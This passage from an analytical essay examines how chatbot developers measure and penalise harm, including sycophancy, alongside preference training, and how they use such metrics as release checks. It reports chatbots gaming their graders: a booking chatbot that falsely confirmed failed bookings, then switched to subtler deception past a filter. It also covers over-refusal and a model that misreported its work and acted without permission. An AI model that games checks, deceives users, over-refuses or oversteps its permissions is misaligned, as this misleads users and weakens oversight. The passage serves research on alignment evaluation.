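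Defenders of an independent harm metric can reply that preference ratings also contain value judgments, since someone chose the annotators and wrote their instructions. Those judgments are hard to inspect once they are encoded in a reward model's weights, whereas users and outside experts can read a written standard and object to it. This answers the charge that only harm metrics are partial, but it doesn't show that a developer may override an adult's informed choice.

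A better reply is to narrow what the metric scores. In the tablets example, it could penalise the false statement that feeling fine shows the tablets are unnecessary, but not an accurate answer that helps a well-informed person decide to stop. Users would still decide according to their own values, and the metric would cover only the accuracy of the information they rely on. Guidelines for Anthropic's Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), make a related distinction by including consent among the factors for weighing a harm, as when someone wants information that could endanger only themselves.

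Narrowing the metric leaves out some real cases. A person who wants comfort after a bad day may knowingly accept a one-sided answer, and reasonable people will disagree about whether a chatbot should provide one every night for a year. The paternalism objection is strong here, especially against overruling the user's choice. But a metric can flag such conversations for human review without automatically blocking them. The objection is weak when the harm falls on someone else who did not consent to it.

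### The cost of false alarms

Harmful answers are rare in most uses, so even a fairly accurate metric can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful. A metric that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 harmful answers and 495 harmless ones. Training the chatbot to avoid everything flagged would teach it to refuse or contradict people mainly when they had done nothing wrong.

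Evasive answers carry risks too. Under the guidelines in *Constitutional adapters*, Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because withholding information has its own downsides. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one model to stay neutral and gave it statements from users who intended to do something harmful. The model took an explicit position on fewer than 1% of them. When a user said he had cheated on his girlfriend, it assured him that his feelings were valid and did not address the cheating.

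False alarms are therefore a reason to count needless refusals and needless contradictions as errors, and to set a limit on those errors before using a metric in training. False alarms matter less in a search, where a person can discard 495 harmless finds, though this takes some time. The amount of over-refusal that results depends on the training method.

### Gaming the harm metric

The most serious objection is that if optimisation finds the errors in a reward model, it will also find the errors in a harm metric. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested language models as safety judges by adding apologies, citations or chatty offers of further help to the answers, and concluded that the judges can be swayed by such superficial features. A chatbot trained against one of these judges could learn to apologise before giving the same bad advice. Shapira and colleagues raise the problem for their own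 proposed remedy, a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs. The penalty depends on a detector of agreement, and a chatbot trained against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing.

Even a metric that misses harmful outputs at random can't measure the harm that remains once developers have trained away everything it catches. Suppose they train the chatbot until it produces none of the 900 harmful outputs that such a metric catches. The measured harm rate is then zero, although the 100 outputs it misses remain. The training has still done some good, since only 5 of the 50 best-liked harmful outputs survive, compared with 40 under the clustered metric.

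Developers can keep a second metric out of training and replace it from time to time. This slows the problem but does not end it, because a developer who keeps revising a model until it passes a test is also optimising against that test. Afrin and Shihab give some reason to think the damage can be gradual. If extreme errors are rare enough, there is a limit on how much the winning answer's score is expected to overstate its quality, and that limit grows only with $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates searched. Going from 4 candidates to 64 raises the limit by about 73%. They also warn that an outside check has its own errors, which look exactly like errors shared by all the judges, and recommend using two checks that work in different ways.

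### Improving the ratings instead

If the trouble lies in the preference signal, developers could repair the signal and avoid disputes over who defines harm. The best-tested repair is hindsight feedback, in which people rate an answer after learning its consequences. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model generates the outcome, and an evaluator rates the service after seeing that outcome. The simulator can forecast the outcome without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the future sound better than it is, even when the forecasts are inaccurate.

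The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. When asked for a television with 8K resolution when none was in stock, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the products had it, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. In the human study, shoppers' average true utility was 0.43 with hindsight training and −0.16 without, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, modestly better than the original model at 0.685 and the model trained on immediate ratings at 0.700.

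Simulation removes the incentive to deceive but doesn't correct honest mistakes. If the chatbot and the simulator share the mistaken assumption that a patient who feels fine can stop taking blood pressure tablets, the simulated patient will do well and rate the advice highly. Hindsight comparisons can also give too little weight to rare, serious harms. Suppose stopping causes noticeable harm within a year for one patient in 50, and the other 49 still prefer the answer that told them what they wanted to hear. Comparisons would favour that answer 98% of the time, however badly the other patient fared, because they record only which answer each patient preferred.

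Delayed ratings from real users avoid the simulator's mistakes. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes the design of BITE, a system that asks people for their opinion of an answer straight away and again after they have used it. But some users never discover the harm. On Claude.ai, people who adopted false beliefs during a conversation still rated it above average, and many of them would still hold those beliefs when a second survey reached them.

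Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators, sampling for a diversity of views, and reweighting the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed. The weak preference for agreement in Community Alignment makes this approach plausible. More varied raters can cancel out errors peculiar to one group, but not errors that nearly everyone makes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reward models: as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training converges on the behaviour that the biased average rewards. Reweighting can go further, but only if developers know which of the users' claims are false. They can't learn this from the raters' preferences, so reweighting already relies on an independent standard.

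### Letting other people veto an answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute part of the sycophancy in personal advice to training that considers only the user. In pluralistic preference optimisation, which they introduced in October 2026, a language model reads a user's account of a conflict and picks the three most relevant people affected by it. It then writes ten varied replies, some from their points of view. A frozen copy of the model plays the user and each of these people, and decides whether each would accept or veto a reply that endorses or criticises the user. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes. For example, when a researcher asks whether to have an AI write their conference reviews, the people whose papers are under review can veto a reply that recommends it as self-care.

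The method worked well on the problem it was built for. Across four model families, endorsement of statements describing harmful intentions fell from 34.4% to 3.4% on average. In disputes where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. The endorsement figures count only replies that took an explicit side. On the harmful statements, the original Qwen model took a side in 16% of its replies and the trained one in 86%, so the rates before and after training are based on very different shares of the replies. Training also made Qwen more likely to blame writers whom the community had cleared.

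The veto lets the method overrule the user's preference, but the model itself simulates the judges. The researchers acknowledge that these simulated people may reflect stereotypes or cultural biases. If the model has a medical fact wrong, the patient's simulated spouse will have it wrong too. The researchers also needed an outside standard to test the method, so they used human advice and the Reddit verdicts. Reddit users have their own norms, but they were not trying to please the person who posted.

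### Harm to people who never rate the answer

Improved ratings are weakest as evidence that a model avoids harm when the rater is not the person harmed. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) used clinical guidelines and professional references to build 450 cases in which someone seeks advice for a child, an elderly parent or an animal. In some conversations, the caregiver asked for a clinically worse option. Among cases that a model had answered appropriately when asked neutrally, the share that ended in inappropriate care was 10 to 51 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when the caregiver made this request than when they asked ordinary follow-up questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 7% of cases in its first answer, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth turn. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine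 for a baby who was spitting up.

The baby can't rate the advice. A parent rating it a month later may be satisfied, particularly if the spitting up stopped on its own and the parent credited the medicine. A simulated baby could veto the answer only if the model playing it could identify the medicine as unnecessary. In 112 matched cases about older people, the models deferred to an adult child's preference about as much as to the patient's own, and often didn't ask what the patient wanted.

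The study also gives a practical example of an independent harm metric. Its standard of appropriate care came from clinical sources, so it did not depend on which answers people liked. The scoring was less independent because a language model applied that standard to the conversations, although two medical trainees reviewed a sample of 60.

Many harms occur outside the conversation between user and model. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people who were not using the system. Many of these incidents, such as deepfakes, have little to do with training on approval, but a survey of satisfied users would not have found them. Denton and colleagues add harms that spread across a whole population. If millions of people get writing help from the same few models, each may correctly judge the help to be good even as their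 ideas grow more alike. Detecting this requires comparing large collections of writing, because no single user can notice it.

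## Training methods that score preference and harm separately

A harm metric affects a chatbot's behaviour only if its developer acts on it, and the earliest chance to do that is during training. Each answer the model generates in training then gets two scores, one for how much people would like it and one for how harmful it is. Because training requires a single number, the developer must choose a rule for combining the scores, which determines how far popularity can make up for harm.

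### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose the user who wants to stop their blood pressure tablets could get a validating answer that is unusually charming. The reward model gives this answer a preference score $r$ of 3 and the correcting answer a score of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 88% of raters would therefore choose the validating answer. A separate harm model estimates the probability $h$ that each answer is harmful, at 0.8 for the validating answer and 0.1 for the correcting one.

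The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which subtracts harm at a fixed rate $\nu$:

$$R = r - \nu h$$

A gate looks at harm first and lets preference count only for answers that pass. *Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 account of its chat models, uses this version (*Llama 2* (2023) writes it with separate safety and helpfulness models):

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } s < 0.15 \\ \sigma(r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

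Here $s$ is a safety score, equal to $1-h$ in the example, and $\sigma$ maps the preference score into the range from 0 to 1.

The scores can also multiply each other. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used a product to choose among candidate replies from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had to follow a list of rules:

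$$R = \sigma(r - \bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

In this formula $\bar r$ is the average preference score, taken as 0 in the example, and $q_i$ is the probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The table shows the results for the two answers about the tablets, with the winner in bold:

| Rule | Validating answer | Correcting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, ν = 2 | **1.4** | 0.8 |
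| Weighted sum, ν = 4 | −0.2 | **0.6** |
| Gate, untagged prompt | **0.95** | 0.73 |
| Gate, tagged prompt | 0.2 | **0.9** |
| Product, one rule | 0.19 | **0.66** |
| Product, 23 rules, one of them broken | **0.89** | 0.73 |

Under a weighted sum, the harmful answer wins whenever its lead in preference is larger than $\nu$ times its excess harm, so a high enough preference score can outweigh the harm penalty at any fixed weight. A weight of 4 is enough here, but if training finds a version of the validating answer with a preference score of 5, that version scores 1.8 and wins again.

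Under the gate, the validating answer wins on an untagged prompt because its safety score of 0.2 is just above the threshold. At 0.1 it would have lost, however much people liked it. On such prompts, the gate therefore stops a well-liked harmful answer only if the harm model is confident enough to score it below the threshold, since the safety score has no effect above that point.

With a single rule, multiplying the preference and rule scores also limits how much likeability can raise an answer's score. The preference factor can't exceed 1, so the validating answer can't score more than 0.2. But Sparrow had 23 rules, and the formula takes the geometric mean of the rule scores. An answer that probably breaks one rule and certainly follows the other 22 loses only about 7% of its score. The validating answer would then score below the correcting one only if the rule model were at least 99.8%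 sure of the violation.

A constraint works differently, because it limits the model's average harm instead of ranking answers one at a time:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[h] \le d$$

In practice, training uses a weighted sum $r - \lambda h$ and keeps adjusting the weight. After each step, with $\bar h$ as the average harm of recent answers and $\eta$ as a step size, it sets

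$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar h - d)\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this weight grows while the model exceeds its harm budget, which strengthens the penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, uses a multiplier because a fixed weight can still favour high-reward behaviour that exceeds the budget.

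Suppose the starting model validates the plan to stop the tablets 20% of the time, $\beta$ is 1, and the harm limit is 0.17, which allows validation 10% of the time. The multiplier settles at about 4.0. If the validating answer's preference score rises to 5, the multiplier rises to about 6.9 and validation returns to 10%, so the higher score does not make validation more common.

However, one multiplier usually covers many prompts. Suppose that on 5 prompts in 100 the harmful answer leads by 5 points instead of 2. The model then meets the same average limit with a multiplier of about 4.5, but it gives the harmful answer 7% of the time on the ordinary prompts and 61% of the time on the five where that answer is best liked. A developer who checked only the average would miss this difference.

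### Separate labels from paid raters

The first step towards these designs was to ask raters about help and harm separately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help with writing, questions or plans, and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In another, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They then trained a single reward model on both kinds of comparison, so each reply got one score that covered both help and harm.

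Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, or only on harmlessness comparisons, did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model trained only on helpfulness tended to give the more harmful reply to a provocation a higher score, presumably because that reply did what the user asked. Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved this, especially in large models. Giving harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Crowdworkers found chatbots trained on both kinds very helpful, and much less harmful than chatbots trained on helpfulness alone.

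Many early versions over-refused, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a reply like "I can't answer that" earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Their data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked out the worst replies, and so never showed the model what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the over-refusal.

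The harm labels were also narrow. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American elections much higher than an honest admission of not knowing. Crowdworkers trying to provoke a bank robbery plan won't produce labels that correct this kind of mistake, which is also the mistake in the validating answer about the tablets. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, kept human judgments of helpfulness but used a language model to judge harmlessness. This made the harm labels less dependent on crowdworkers' reactions, though language models also make errors.

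Sparrow's developers, Glaese and colleagues, replaced the general idea of harm with specific rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They based the rules on published research about harmful language and technology, and consulted a legal expert about the rules on professional advice. They gave each paid participant one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it, then report whether it had. They trained a rule model on these reports and a preference model on people's choices between replies. Reinforcement learning used the sum of the two models' scores, each rescaled to a similar range.

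When Glaese and colleagues trained a model on the preference score alone, people liked its replies far more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule score and adversarial conversations reduced the violations, and people still clearly preferred the replies to those of the original model. The finished model, Sparrow, broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which participants tried to make it do so. The study varied the reward and measured both preference and rule-breaking, so it provides some of the most direct evidence that a preference reward can increase harm and that a separate score can counter it.

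Training did not reduce violations of some rules, including those against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes and insults. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these sensitive subjects, and Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a bad answer. The researchers also suspect that many people who supplied preferences had never worked with the rules, and so rewarded answers that broke them without realising it. Although the rules came from outside the preference data, paid participants judged whether answers broke them, and participants can report a medical error only if they recognise it.

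Meta's annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw unsafe answers, such as unqualified medical advice, then chose the safest reply according to written guidelines. One reward model learned from these choices and another from choices about helpfulness. The two models performed similarly on comparisons labelled for safety, partly because Meta trained each on some of the other's data. The safety model predicted the annotators' choice 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

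The gate also missed 45% of unsafe answers at the threshold of 0.15, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. The missed answers kept their helpfulness scores unless Meta had tagged the prompt as risky. Tags work well for requests that sound dangerous, but a cheerful message from someone who feels well enough to stop taking their tablets might not be tagged.

When Meta increased the safety data from zero to about 100,000 examples, safety scores rose and average helpfulness stayed level, according to its own reward models. Over several rounds of red-teaming, the number of successful attacks each tester found per hour on the smallest model also fell, from 1.8 to 0.45. *Llama 2* reports needless refusals on only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, though the rate grew with the amount of safety data. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they looked dangerous,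 such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### A limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the constraint and its multiplier into RLHF. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on both the harm rankings and the safety labels, so that a cost above zero means an unsafe answer.

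Ideally, the researchers would have required every answer to have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost, with an adjustable margin. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the raters more consistent. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

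Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of data collection and training, the rate fell to 2.45%. Human evaluators' scores imply they would also find the final model more helpful than the original in about 89% of comparisons.

To test the multiplier, the researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both goals, but by less than the multiplier did. GPT-4 judged this comparison, which covered only the first round of training. The much larger fall in harm over three rounds also reflects new data, since the researchers added successful attacks to the prompts from the second round onward.

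The harm labels in this experiment were separate from the preference labels but not very independent of them, because the same crowdworkers ranked helpfulness, labelled harm and judged the final model. If they found a confident medical error both helpful and safe, it would pass all three checks. Dai and colleagues also drew many of their test prompts from safety datasets and attacks, and their main results don't include a rate of needless refusals. A model could do well on such a test and still refuse harmless requests that sound risky.

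Later work has made the limit stricter or easier to apply:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. Its method requires the model to meet the limit with a high, chosen probability.
- *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two versions of the procedure converge on the best solution without a reward model.
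- *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the limit to every temporary version of the model that people interact with during training.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.
- *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a constraint on each training example instead of on the average, which addresses the weakness in the 100-prompt example. It teaches the model to give standard refusals to unsafe prompts.

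These methods control only what the cost model measures. If the cost model rates a flattering answer as safe, a guarantee that average cost will stay below the limit does not prevent the trained model from giving that answer.

### Written rules and the cost of refusing

OpenAI tried taking the harm score away from raters altogether. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it refuses, that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

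$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers fitted the weights to example answers. For each prompt, they had a model write an ideal answer, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one, then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them correctly, aiming for a margin of at least one point. In the tablets example, a one-point margin requires a weight of about 4.3 on harm. This is a principled way to set a fixed weight, but the result depends on the answers available at the time. With that weight, the more charming version, which has a preference score of 5, would still get the highest total reward.

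Mu and colleagues compared three models. They trained the first only on helpfulness data, the second on helpfulness data plus human safety labels, and the third with the rules. All the figures are rates of error, so lower is better:

| | Helpfulness only | Human safety labels | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, judged by people | 6.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Needless refusals, judged by people | 1.9% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
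| Unsafe answers to risky prompts from real users | 30.7% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Needless refusals of harmless prompts that look risky | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Training on human labels removed almost all unsafe answers, but the model then refused about 15% of harmless requests in the human evaluation. Training with the rules was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals. Mu and colleagues combine the two error rates into one score, which was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels. That score counts both errors about equally, so it is a poor guide where an unsafe answer could lead to a death and a refusal would only annoy the user. The three models performed about equally well on four general tests of knowledge and language.

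Their first attempt with human labels had produced a model that achieved a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. The annotators' comparisons had included too few examples that ranked such refusals low, so the reward model had not learned to penalise them. After the researchers repaired the data, they still got the 15% rate in the table. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human labels reduced needless refusals by 16% in a smaller model.

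The rules depend less on preference than any of the earlier harm labels. Researchers wrote them and a language model applies them, so an annotator's liking for an answer no longer directly affects the harm score. When people did the labelling, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

But the grader has to be accurate. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled, the smallest grader was right about 44% of the time and the largest 94%, and weaker graders produced models that refused more. The scores in the bottom two rows of the table also rely on the same statements and grader that supplied the training reward, although the prompts were new. The human evaluators were members of the research team, but they didn't know which model had written each answer.

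In 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which judges whether the answer is safe instead of first deciding whether to accept or refuse the request. A model trained this way can explain the general dangers of a chemical and leave out the instructions for making it. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, also scores only the answer, and it treats over-refusal as a second thing to limit:

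$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful requests}}[p_h] \le \varepsilon_h, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless requests}}[p_r] \le \varepsilon_r$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability that the answer gives real help with a harmful request, and $p_r$ is the probability that it declines or deflects a harmless one. Each limit has its own multiplier. If the model refuses too many harmless requests, the multiplier on refusals rises and pushes the model back towards answering. Safe RLHF limited only harm and relied on the helpfulness score to discourage refusals. OpenAI's rules penalised needless refusals directly, but with weights that stayed fixed during training.

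Under this design, an answer can count as harmful only if the dataset labels the request as harmful. A question about whether to stop taking tablets is a harmless request, so a friendly, validating answer would probably count as useful and receive almost the full reward. OpenAI's rules have a similar gap, since the policy in the experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Most of these methods guard against harmful requests and forbidden kinds of text, so they can miss sycophancy, which usually does harm through bad answers to innocent questions.

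### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues derived a correction specifically for sycophancy. They require that preference training not make the model agree with a user's false belief more often than it did before. Among the models that meet this condition, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced. They prove that exactly one such model exists, and that RLHF produces it if the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief.

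The size of the penalty follows from the reweighting formula behind the covariance theorem. As before, $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the trained model agrees at a rate of

$$\frac{p\,m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda}}{p\,m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

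This equals the starting rate $p$ exactly when $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$. Solving for $\lambda$, and allowing for cases where no penalty is necessary, gives

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the muscle-and-fat example, agreement earned a reward of 1.0 and correction 0.5, so the smallest sufficient penalty is 0.5 at any optimisation pressure. At $\beta = 4$, this penalty brings agreement down from 76% to the original 30%. It changes little else. The trained model favours one correction over another as strongly as before, so it still learns to choose clear and tactful ones.

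The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing. To cut agreement to 5% at $\beta = 4$, a developer would need a penalty of about 1.02, which is larger than the smallest correction and moves the model further from the RLHF result.

The right penalty can also change with the optimisation pressure. In the example in which a few eloquent agreeing answers scored 3 and most scored 0, no penalty is needed at $\beta = 1$, but the penalty must be about 0.53 at $\beta = 2$ and 1.25 at $\beta = 4$. If the developer set the penalty at 0.53 and then trained at $\beta = 4$, the model would still agree 89% of the time.

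Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls enough on others.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement score from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-N sampling. That result supports the general idea, but it doesn't show whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would.

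The penalty also requires judging whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer agrees with it, and raters' preferences can't supply either judgment. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with a language model, a small classifier or a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity. Even a small share of missed answers can make the penalty much less effective. If the detector in the muscle-and-fat example misses one agreeing answer in five, at random, then with the penalty of 0.5 and $\beta = 4$, agreement rises to 49% instead of staying at 30%, and about two-thirds of the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

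### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tested two simpler remedies on the chatbots that had learned to manipulate simulated users. Both leave the thumbs-up reward as it is but change the examples the chatbots learn from.

The researchers first mixed safety data into every round of training, using HH-RLHF and a similar dataset from Peking University. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-like setting, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the examples. The chatbot's results on standard tests did improve, with sycophancy in answers falling to 0.06, from 0.14 before any training on user feedback, and toxicity falling from 0.12 to 0.04. A developer who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the chatbot was safer than the original. The safety data had taught it to behave well on prompts like those in the datasets, but the simulated users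 kept rewarding harm in the therapy conversations.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the good examples used to train the chatbot. They tested filters based on a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best, and combining the strengths of different versions did not always help.

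The filters failed in two ways. In the therapy-like and political settings, where the harm was obvious, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the settings with subtler harm, the judge missed more. The booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but began to steer users away from booking, which is harder for a judge or a user to recognise as deception. The filter had blocked the most rewarding deception, so the chatbot learned another that could pass.

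Williams and colleagues advise developers to inspect suspicious answers from the training conversations and to build tests for the specific ways a chatbot could game its feedback.

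## Harm metrics as release checks

Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to get past the filter used in its training. A model can't learn to get past a harm metric in this way if the developer keeps the metric out of training and uses it only to decide whether to release the finished model.

### Why training wears out a metric

Suppose a language model grades 1,000 answers to people who want to stop their blood pressure tablets. It flags 95% of the answers that openly endorse stopping, but only 20% of those that do harm by leaving out the risk. The developer then penalises flagged answers in training, while still rewarding answers that users like. With invented numbers, the result might be:

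| In 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly endorse stopping | 80 | 4 |
| Leave out the risk | 20 | 60 |
| **Harmful answers in total** | 100 | 64 |
| **Harmful answers flagged** | 80 | 16 |

The reported rate of harm falls from 8% to 1.6%, while the true rate falls only from 10% to 6.4%. Training has improved the chatbot but made the grader less useful as a check. The grader used to miss one harmful answer in five and now misses three in four, because training has removed most of the harmful answers it can detect.

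To find out whether a chatbot has learned to satisfy its grader, testers need another grader that makes different mistakes. The original grader would overlook the same omissions in answers to new questions, so using it again would show only whether the chatbot's good behaviour extends beyond the questions it trained on. In their experiment with written rubrics, Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore measured sycophancy with a grader that had different instructions from the training judge and used labels showing whether each user's claim was valid.

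Developers can also keep whole tests out of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes two tests of whether the model respects restrictions. OpenAI built both tests only after training had finished. It also ran fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half the prompts in these tests came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

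Even a held-out metric loses some value when a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a chatbot passes if it fails at most 4% of 400 test cases, and a candidate's true failure rate is 5%. That candidate has about a 21% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten such candidates and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 91%. The one that passes has only about a 21% chance of passing again on 400 new cases. Such a candidate would pass a single test of 3,300 cases less than 1% of the time, but a larger test doesn't help with faults the grader can't detect.

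### OpenAI's promises after the rollback

Before OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it used its tests of deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) more to track progress than to block launches. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process.

In May 2025 the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on rough measurements or staff's impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

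Under these rules, users' approval would no longer be enough to override staff's doubts. But OpenAI set no maximum rate of sycophancy and didn't explain how it would settle disagreements between its testers and users, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a launch broke the rules.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included sycophancy scores. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, which suggests the improvement went beyond the fixed test messages. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the grader used for that reward, or one that misses the same kinds of flattery, also scored the live answers, those kinds of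 flattery could have persisted undetected.

OpenAI reports testing GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users who respond to what the chatbot writes. The model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three, but OpenAI gives no minimum score for release alongside these results. The alignment tests in the main text cover ignored restrictions, false reports about completed work and unauthorised actions, but not flattery. OpenAI does have an alignment evaluation that can block a model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes this evaluation as a condition for using the model inside the company.

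Comparing each model with the last one is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit, because a new model can pass with the same faults as its predecessor and performance can decline gradually over several releases. On one test of hateful requests that combined images and text, GPT-6 Astra scored below its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. If a developer passed every decline too small to be significant, five releases in a row could each lose a point, and the fifth would score five points below the original model.

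Later in September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at long tasks and at writing. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes pressed ahead without asking permission.

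The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a more capable model because of its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, since neither fault was flattery, though misreporting completed work resembles the false booking confirmations that simulated users rewarded. The 2025 promise would be harder to keep for a model that users had already tried and clearly preferred.

OpenAI still designs, runs and interprets most of its own release tests, and it can make ordinary mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests that it had misconfigured. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce described a partial remedy in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and assess how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation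 and reward hacking.

### Choosing the cases

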